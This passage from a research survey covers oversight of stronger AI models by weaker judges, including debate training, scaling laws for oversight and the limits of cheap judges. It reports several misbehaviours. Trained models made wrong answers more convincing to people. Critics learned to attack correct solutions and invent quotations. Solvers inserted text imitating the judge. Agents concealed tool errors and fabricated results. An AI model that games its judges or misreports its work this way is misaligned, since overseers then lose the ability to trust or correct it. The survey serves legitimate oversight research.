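| 5 | 89.9% | 9.9% | 62.9% | 89% |
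| 10 | 54.5% | 45.5% | 73.7% | 90% |
| 15 | 13.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 90% |

At first, training on the verdicts works very well because it removes ordinary mistakes. Accuracy peaks after three rounds and then collapses, while approval keeps rising. The judge is as likely to accept each kind of answer as it was at the start, but its false acceptance rate rises from 22% to 90% because the wrong answers that remain are the ones it is worst at catching.

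In this model, accuracy rises only while the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, since a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. But false rejections matter here too. If the judge accepted 95% of the right answers, it would accept the convincing mistakes slightly less often than the right answers, and the mistakes would gradually disappear.

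Real training is less tidy and can find strategies that were too rare to see beforehand, but a simpler form of selection already shows the effect. *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce 50 solutions to each problem, then calculated the result of drawing several at random and keeping the one that a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, rated highest. Drawing more solutions raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy on programming problems, but the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points on grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

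Showing the judge a critic's objections reduced the damage on programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. But the experiment used only 28 questions in total, and the judge had to give its verdict in a single token (a word or part of a word), without reasoning first.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The best-known evidence that this happens with human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long texts from QuALITY, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve programming challenges from APPS.

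People were too slow and expensive to supply the reward during training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on human judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

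Afterwards, people judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers to reading questions had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. The ten who judged programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from chat preferences | Programs |
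|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The students were no less careful with programs from the trained model. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass every test a student wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on testing. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained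 model's program passed all of the student's own tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. The models' accuracy improved, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

### How much of the 2024 result survives

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code for the reading experiments cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. The model being trained often couldn't learn which answer was right, and the reward could favour only arguments that sounded good.

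They repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

That last result doesn't settle whether people would have been misled, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also counted reward hacking only when accuracy fell, whereas the main finding of the 2024 study was that human approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

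The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that developers with limited computing power often cut long inputs, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long text. But their paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits.

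The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. The reading experiments are better evidence for a narrower claim, that when neither the model nor the reward has access to what makes an answer right, training can improve only how the answer sounds. They provide little evidence about how often this happens when both have the information they need.

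### Better solutions and a worse judge

Debate could protect a judge during training, because an opponent has a reason to point out each convincing mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that training the debaters made judges more accurate. But the debaters argued for assigned answers, so training couldn't change which answer a model gave.

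In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had a proposer write its own solution to a competition mathematics problem, a critic attack the solution, and a judge decide whether to accept it. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard test set. The same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both proposer and critic, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

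The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose during training, more than when the judge saw only the proposer's side but less than when the reward came from the correct answers. With a second Qwen3 model as the judge, these differences mostly disappeared, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could reply and the critic then spoke again. After about 50 training steps in this version, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate. The researchers found that the judge was rejecting correct solutions far more often, and they saw in the transcripts that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes the critic first called a solution correct, then attacked it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger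 judge showed the same trend, but more slowly.

A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still train a better solver. Wells and colleagues compared the reward for each attempt with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance rate to 20% for correct solutions and 5% for wrong ones. The judge then rejects four in five correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours it. If the two rates became equal, the solver could no longer learn from the rewards to favour correct solutions.

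The size of the benefit remains uncertain because the researchers present their results as curves from a single random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than into the comparison. They blame the exploitation on the rules, which reward the critic for every rejection and give it the last word. They suggest penalising false objections or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but haven't shown that either would work.

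### Debate training that kept the judge accurate

In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues got a more encouraging result (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge evaluates each answer without hearing from an opponent. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they didn't train.

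In debate, one copy of the model wrote a solution and another wrote a short critique. The judge read both and gave eight independent verdicts. If six accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

| | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| AI feedback without a critic, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Debate, at its peak | 74.7% |
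| Reward from correct answers, at its peak | 77.3% |

The trained model started slightly below the judge and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the peak of AI feedback without a critic. If the gap is measured from the judge's own score, as in weak-to-strong training, the share recovered (PGR) is about 0.56 without a critic and 0.76 with one.

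How accuracy changed after the peak matters more than the 2-point difference at the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with debate it levelled off after about 40% of training. This makes debate safer to use without an answer key, since stopping training late barely reduces accuracy.

The researchers detected the exploitation with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it doesn't reward a judge for accepting everything. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

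In the transcripts, the model trained without a critic inserted comments imitating the judge or the opponent into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial. The debate-trained solutions contained no such comments, although some still skipped steps or declared the problem flawed.

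The solver probably changed more slowly under debate, because the researchers used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each training batch went to improving solutions. That could account for part of the delay in exploitation, whatever the critic says, but it wouldn't easily explain the higher peak.

### Keeping the critic from winning too easily

Debate worked only with a strict word limit on the critic. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

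Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that argues like a determined defence lawyer, because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer. They are less happy with the capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws in the transcripts.

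The team also tested a weaker judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The judge's verdicts got worse fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could reply. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a reply was almost the same as with the normal judge in the shorter debate. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

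It isn't clear whether developers need to train the critic. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, since an untrained critic may be enough only when the judge is under little pressure. Choosing among a few dozen solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does.

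A further test suggests that the judge limits how much a critic can help. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdicts or that those verdicts were too noisy.

Finally, they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as before. This is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because training might not remove a learned tendency to mislead the judge as easily as it overrode a prompt.

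### Finding the point where approval and accuracy separate

Developers can't tell from a judge's score before training how long its verdicts will remain useful as a reward. They can measure this by setting aside problems with known answers and testing the model on them at regular intervals during training. At each test, they would record the model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that the judge accepts, and how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. They would then report when accuracy stops rising or starts to fall while the judge's approval rate continues to rise, and how much accuracy is lost afterwards.

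The direction in which approval and accuracy are changing is more informative than the gap between them. In the worked example, accuracy has been falling since the third round, but approval is still below it after the eighth (68% compared with 73%). Someone waiting for approval to overtake accuracy would notice the problem far too late. A comparison of only the start and end of training, like the human evaluations in 2024, can't show when accuracy starts to fall.

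A judge can also reject more correct solutions as the solver improves, as happened in the debates run by Wells and colleagues. The reward alone would have been misleading, and the solver's accuracy alone would not have revealed that the critic was exploiting the judge. Recording false acceptances and false rejections separately shows whether the solver or the critic is exploiting the judge.

With a test set of 250 problems and an accuracy of about 73%, the margin of error would be about ±5.5 points, more than twice the difference between the two peaks in the DeepMind experiment.

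When nobody can check the work, developers would have to mix in problems with known answers. Wells and colleagues note that these problems could reveal a decline in the judge's accuracy even if most training tasks had no answer key. However, the separation point may differ between kinds of task. Arcadia Alignment's judge worsened selection on programming problems but improved it on grid puzzles, so a test on the puzzles alone would have missed the failure.

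## How oversight success changes as the capability gap widens

Most experiments so far paired a weak judge with one or two stronger models, so they don't show how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens. One hint comes from weak-to-strong training in chess, where students recovered less of the gap when it was large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to the relationship between the capability gap and oversight success, then used them to predict how often oversight would succeed at gaps nobody has tested.

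"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" models oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. With a few exceptions, fourteen language models played both roles against one another in four games, and each model received a separate rating for each role.

### Two kinds of rating

*Elo ratings* come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

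overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower than its opponent succeeds 24% of the time, one rated 400 points lower succeeds 1/11 of the time (about 9%), and one rated 800 points lower succeeds about 1% of the time.

A model's rating in one game, its task rating, can differ from its general ability. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. They expected the task rating to depend on the general rating in three stages. It starts flat, because models below some level can't play at all, much as a toddler can't win at chess. Then it rises in a straight line:

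task rating = lowest task rating + slope × (general rating − rating at which the rise begins)

With a slope of 2, a model that gains 100 points in general ability gains 200 at the task. The curve eventually flattens again because performance at a task can reach a maximum. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are.

The researchers tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can force a win, since the opponent can only move to between 17 and 20, and the player can then reach 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the three stages, though some of the weaker models deviated from them.

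### Debate and Mafia

In Debate, the judge was the overseer, and the opponent was a pair of debaters who argued for opposite answers over three rounds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge's task rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed level. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth, neither rating changed much.

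When both debaters become more capable, so does the one arguing for the right answer. A stronger system could therefore still be better at deceiving a judge, even though the level line looks encouraging for oversight. The researchers also used only 20 questions from each set.

Mafia is a party game in which the villagers try to find out which player secretly belongs to the mafia. In this version, five villagers were the overseers. The mafioso removed one of them each night, and each day the surviving players discussed their suspicions and voted to remove someone. Both sides' task ratings rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' ratings rose faster, so greater ability helped detection more than deception.

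Even if the overseer's task rating rises faster with general capability than its opponent's, that doesn't guarantee success across a large capability gap. The opponent may start from a higher task rating, and when it is the more capable model, its extra capability raises that rating further.

### Letting each approved model oversee the next

One response to a large gap is to cross it in stages. In *nested oversight*, a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it oversees the next, and so on up to the system developers want to use.

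Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that this works by spacing the models evenly in general ability and multiplying the chances of success at each step, since the whole chain fails if any step does. More steps make each contest easier for the overseer but add more chances to fail.

Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 200 points ahead at the task, and both lines have a slope of 1. An opponent with the same general ability as its overseer would then be 200 points behind at the task. In a chain of *n* equal steps, each opponent is 400/*n* points ahead of its overseer in general ability, so it is 400/*n* − 200 points ahead at the task.

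| Steps | Opponent's task lead at each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 points | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −100 points | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Two steps are barely better than one. Four are worse than either because the overseer has to win all four contests, even though it is favoured in each.

The result depends mainly on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. If the task lead in the example were also 400 points, neither side would have that advantage, and a second step would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this balanced case when the slopes are equal. Their numerical results suggest the same when the opponent has the advantage.

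Nesting can greatly increase the success rate when the task favors the overseer. With a general gap of 2,000 points and a task gap of 400, oversight succeeds 9% of the time in a single step and 99.7% of the time in a chain of ten steps. The chain works better because an opponent with the same general ability as its overseer would be 1,600 points behind at the task. For a fixed task gap, a larger general gap therefore makes nested oversight easier, a result Engels and colleagues call counterintuitive.

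### Predictions at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their fitted lines, choosing the best number of steps for each game. They predict that at a general gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in a game involving hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a role-played escape attempt.

A judge guessing at random would win half the debates, so the best of these figures is less than two points above chance. Nesting also helps little in Debate. The debaters' line is almost level, so the first judge faces nearly the same difficulty whether its opponent is slightly or much stronger. If the line were exactly level, any extra step could only lower the overall chance of success.

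The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models in the experiment were more than 274 points apart. The headline figures for a 400-point gap therefore come from extending the lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that the lines never flatten, although in theory they eventually do.

Mafia shows how this can go wrong. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win any of the games except Debate, but the rules they describe suggest otherwise for Mafia. Suppose the villagers ignore the discussion and draw lots each day to decide whom to remove. If the game opens with a night, they have a 1/5 chance of removing the mafioso on the first day and, if they miss, a 1/3 chance on the second, so they win about 47% of the time (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3). If it opens with a day, they win about 38% of the time. A persuasive mafioso might well push weak villagers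 below those figures, but villagers who knew they were outmatched could win much more often than 13.5% of the time by drawing lots.

### General ability as a guide to oversight

Chatbot Arena voters may prefer a reply for its style as well as its quality. Engels and colleagues call the ratings imperfect but reasonably reliable, and suspect that the imperfections explain some of the departures in the counting game.

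A later experiment with a smaller version of Mafia gives more reason for doubt. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), ten models played 14,000 games in which a villager hears from a mafioso and from a detective who knows who the mafioso is, then has to decide which of them to believe. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, did best as the villager, with 85.7% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model in general, was right 50.6% of the time, which is about chance, and ranked below models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

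The difference between those two scores equals roughly 300 points under the Elo formula, more than the whole range of general ratings in the Engels study. The games aren't the same, and a different prompt might have helped Sonnet 4. A trend across many models can also be real even if some of them are far from it. But a developer usually has to rely on a particular overseer, whose general rating could be a poor guide to how well it detects deception.

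The idea that stronger systems are harder to check has better support. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. None of the models had been told to deceive. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

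The judges also accepted slightly more of the correct answers from stronger models, so part of this may be that judges more readily accept anything well written. Their verdicts were yes or no, so Zhou, Xu and colleagues couldn't correct for this by resetting a cut-off, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* did.

The same experiment suggests that a single slope may not describe the overseer at every level of difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at checking them. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly rose. A line fitted to easier tasks could therefore overstate how much a better overseer would help with harder ones.

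### Role-played opponents and older models

In the four games, a prompt told the opponents to try to get past the overseer. Engels and colleagues would have preferred models trained to do this, but they couldn't retrain the many proprietary models they used. In the training experiments with weak judges, models and critics found ways to exploit the judge without being told how. An opponent trained against its overseer might therefore win more often than the prompted ones did, although developers could train the overseer too.

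The models are also out of date. Most of the games took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Newer models may be better in both roles, and the predictions depend on which role has improved more.

### Steps that don't fail independently

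Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. In the worked example, two steps that each succeed half the time give an overall chance of 25%. If both overseers were vulnerable to the same trick, the steps would tend to succeed or fail together, and the overall chance could be as high as 50%. If each overseer succeeded only when the other failed, it would be zero. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could compound errors or reduce them.

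Shared weaknesses do more damage when several checkers examine the same answer and one rejection is enough to stop it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which half the answers are wrong and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones but never rejects a correct one. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, 4.7% would be wrong, about 20 times as many. The example uses invented data, so it shows how large the effect of correlation could be but doesn't measure how correlated real checkers are.

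The steps in a chain of overseers could depend on each other in another way. An approved model might have a small, unnoticed fault that makes it a slightly worse overseer of the next model. The calculation can't represent this because each step in it is either a complete success or a complete failure.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens when developers have to repeat the whole process. If each round had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of every round succeeding would fall to about 50% after 69 rounds. They hope such calculations could eventually estimate the risk of losing control of a powerful AI, but say this would need more realistic games.

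### A small judge with a logic solver

An overseer may not need to become more capable if developers can break its task into easier parts. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that sometimes invented results when their tools failed. A small model answers 15 yes-or-no questions about the record of an agent's actions, such as whether a tool reported an error. A program then combines the answers using fixed rules written in Dafny, a language for software that a computer can prove correct, and a logic solver works out the verdict.

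One rule classes an agent as deceptive if a tool reported an error and the agent gave a substantial answer anyway, without telling the user about the error. In one case, an agent had to read a briefing on media ethics and summarise the three most contentious dilemmas. The tool for opening the file returned an error, and the agent wrote a detailed memo without mentioning the error. A plain model judge rated the agent as honest, but the rule classed it as deceptive.

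Four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, served as both judges and agents. This gave 16 judge-agent pairs, with 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs for each size of agent.

| Accuracy | 7B agents | 72B agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model judges | 78–85% | 62–71% |
| Judges using FormalJudge | 91–96% across all agent sizes | 91–96% across all agent sizes |

Judges working without FormalJudge got worse as the agents grew larger, which fits the results from *Variation in Verification*. With FormalJudge, even the 7-billion-parameter judge was more than 90% accurate on the largest agents. In the terms used by Engels and colleagues, the opponent's line was almost flat, meaning that more capable agents were barely better at evading the judge. FormalJudge's solver adds no knowledge about the agent, unlike the critics in the code experiments, which helped only where they could tell right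 from wrong better than the judge.

Part of the advantage probably comes from how the researchers labelled the runs. They broke the tools on purpose to produce the deceptive runs, and expected an agent to count as deceptive if it gave a substantial answer without admitting the problem. This criterion is nearly the same as the rule above. The standard prompt for the plain judges only asked whether the agent was honest or deceptive, so FormalJudge had a much more precise description of what to look for.

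The rules also consist of a few conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", which an ordinary program could combine as reliably. To find out what the solver contributes, the researchers would have to give a plain judge the same 15 questions and combine its answers with a few lines of ordinary code. They describe a similar comparison, with four questions and a model to combine the answers, but report no score for it in their main results.

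Results on other tasks suggest that it matters how well the rules match the labels. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent, FormalJudge raised accuracy from 63.2% to 94.2% on the broken-tool tasks. On tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, it raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 64.2%. A panel of frontier models supplied the reference verdicts for these tasks, which adds uncertainty to that comparison.

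The solver guarantees only that the verdict follows from the answers to the questions. The verdict can still be wrong if the small model misreads the record, and Zhou, Sheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to such misreadings or to poorly chosen questions. The records in their tasks were fairly easy to read because a failed tool, unlike a flaw in a long mathematical argument, usually left an error message that even a small model could recognise.

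An agent that learned the rules might also find ways around them. It could avoid the rule about undisclosed errors by adding a vague warning about trouble with the file. Another rule covers agents that admit a problem and then invent an answer, but it depends on the small model recognising that the answer is invented. Nobody trained the agents to evade the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how often such evasion would succeed.

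## How many expert labels a weaker judge can replace

All these experiments needed correct labels to measure how well a weak judge did. When a new model outperforms most people at a task, only scarce experts can supply such labels, so developers would like a cheaper model to do most of the marking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

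They measure a judge's accuracy by its *agreement rate*, the share of its verdicts that match the truth, and compare this with the share of questions the model answers correctly. If the judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing the model's answers with its own, its agreement rate equals the share of questions it answers correctly itself. With more than two options, the agreement rate can be higher, because a judge that chose one wrong option will still correctly reject a different wrong one.

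### Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few true ones

Uncorrected verdicts can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models answer all the questions the judge got right and some of the others correctly, and score 90% and 95%. Marked against the judge's answers, the first still gets 90%, but the second gets 85% because it disagrees with the judge on more of the questions the judge got wrong. When Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models using answers from Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on MMLU, the order changed a lot but didn't fully reverse.

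A judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of answers can still put a model's score 5 points too high or too low. If two models are 2 points apart, a developer who knows nothing else about the judge's errors would need it to agree with the truth on more than 99% of each model's answers to rank them.

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's average using a small random sample that experts also label. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 100,000 answers. On a sample of 500, experts accept 90% and the judge accepts 81%. The judge is about 9 points too strict, so the corrected estimate is 89%. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average over many samples. But its precision depends mainly on the 500 expert labels, and another million verdicts from the judge would hardly improve it.

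### Why the saving stops at half

The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdict and the truth, counting each as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With unlimited cheap verdicts, the best possible result is:

saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 500 expert labels, combined with the judge's verdicts, give as precise an estimate as 1,000 expert labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using a random sample of labels can do better, unless it also models how the scores depend on the questions. The squared correlation, ρ², is the share of the variation in the truth that the verdicts account for, and the expert labels have to account for the rest.

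Dorner and colleagues find the largest possible correlation with calculus, but simple counting leads to the same bound:

1. The judge's mistakes are the right answers it rejects and the wrong answers it accepts. The model's mistakes are the wrong answers the judge rejects and the wrong answers it accepts. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. At most half of the answers it rejects are therefore wrong.
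2. At most half of the accepted answers are wrong too, because the theorem assumes that judge and model are each right at least half the time.
3. In a group where a share *v* of the answers is wrong, the variation is *v*(1 − *v*). Since *v* is at most one half in both groups, this is at least *v*/2. Averaged over the two groups, the remaining variation is at least *w*/2, where *w* is the share of all answers that are wrong.
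4. The total variation is *w*(1 − *w*). Dividing the total by the remainder gives a saving factor of at most 2(1 − *w*), which is always below 2.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes, all of them false alarms. The judge accepts 800 answers, all correct, and rejects 200, half of them correct. The variance in correctness is 0 among the accepted answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 among the rejected ones, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Before the judge's verdicts, the variance was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. So 1 − ρ² is 0.05/0.09, ρ² is 0.44, and the saving factor is 1.8.

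The formula in the paper gives the same result. It uses the model's accuracy *b* (0.9), the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *p* (800/900, or 0.889), and the share of all answers that it accepts, *a* (0.8):

ρ² = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (*p* − *a*)² / (*a*(1 − *a*)) = 9 × 0.0889² / 0.16 = 0.44

A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels would need about 556. No judge that is at most as accurate as the model could save more here, because the limit, 2(1 − 0.1), is also 1.8. This saving requires giving the judge the right weight. Applying the correction in full would save nothing, while giving equal weight to the corrected estimate and the experts' own average achieves the full factor of 1.8.

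The agreement rate alone doesn't determine the saving. All three judges below agree with the truth on 900 of the 1,000 answers.

| Wrong answers caught, of 100 | Right answers rejected, of 900 | ρ² | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

A judge can even get the average score exactly right without replacing any expert labels. If 10% of the answers were wrong and the judge rejected 10% at random, it would report the correct pass rate of 90% and agree with the truth 82% of the time, but its verdicts would be unrelated to which answers were wrong.

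### Estimating a score and catching a failure

The judge in the worked example catches every failure, although it is no more accurate than the model. Experts who read only the 200 answers it rejects would find all 100 wrong ones with a fifth of the work of reading every answer. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how many expert labels a judge can save when a developer estimates a model's score, not how many individual failures the judge can catch.

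The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample. If the developer knew that the judge in the example never missed a failure, the experts could label only rejected answers, and the saving factor would be 9. If instead 1% of the accepted answers were wrong, the best division of labels between the two groups would give a factor of about 3. But the developer can find out how often the judge misses failures only by having experts label some accepted answers.

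Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that cleverer sampling might do better. They split MMLU into its 57 subjects, in case a judge that was weaker overall was stronger in some. When GPT-4 judged two models better than itself, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can replace more expert labels. The limit rises to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. The limit of 2 therefore applies when checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, not when checking is much easier.

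### Savings on real tests

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for pairs of real models on MMLU, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses. It was below 2 in almost every case, even when stronger models judged weaker ones. On MMLU it was often much lower, and it reached 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor was still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5, and slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured savings could differ for newer pairs, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

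Other ways of correcting the judge don't remove the limit. One uses the judge's two error rates to calculate how many wrong answers would produce the observed number of rejections. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method.

The theorem does not apply to methods that allow some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which may bias the estimate slightly but makes it less variable. The best version, which also sorts the answers by the judge's confidence, reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so that reduction is like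 having about 1.4 times as many expert labels. The largest gains came when there were few expert labels.

### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

The saving is much smaller if the judge makes all of the model's mistakes and some of its own. On yes-or-no questions, such a judge accepts every wrong answer. Dorner and colleagues show that the saving factor is then at most 1.125. There is still a small saving because every answer the judge rejects is right.

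Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often just because they are both usually right. Two models with independent errors and 90% accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while two with 50% accuracy will do so on only half. The measure corrects for this:

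similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two 90% accurate models agree on 91% of yes-or-no questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Independent errors would give a similarity of 0, and identical answers would give 1. For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and they use the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice.

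They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

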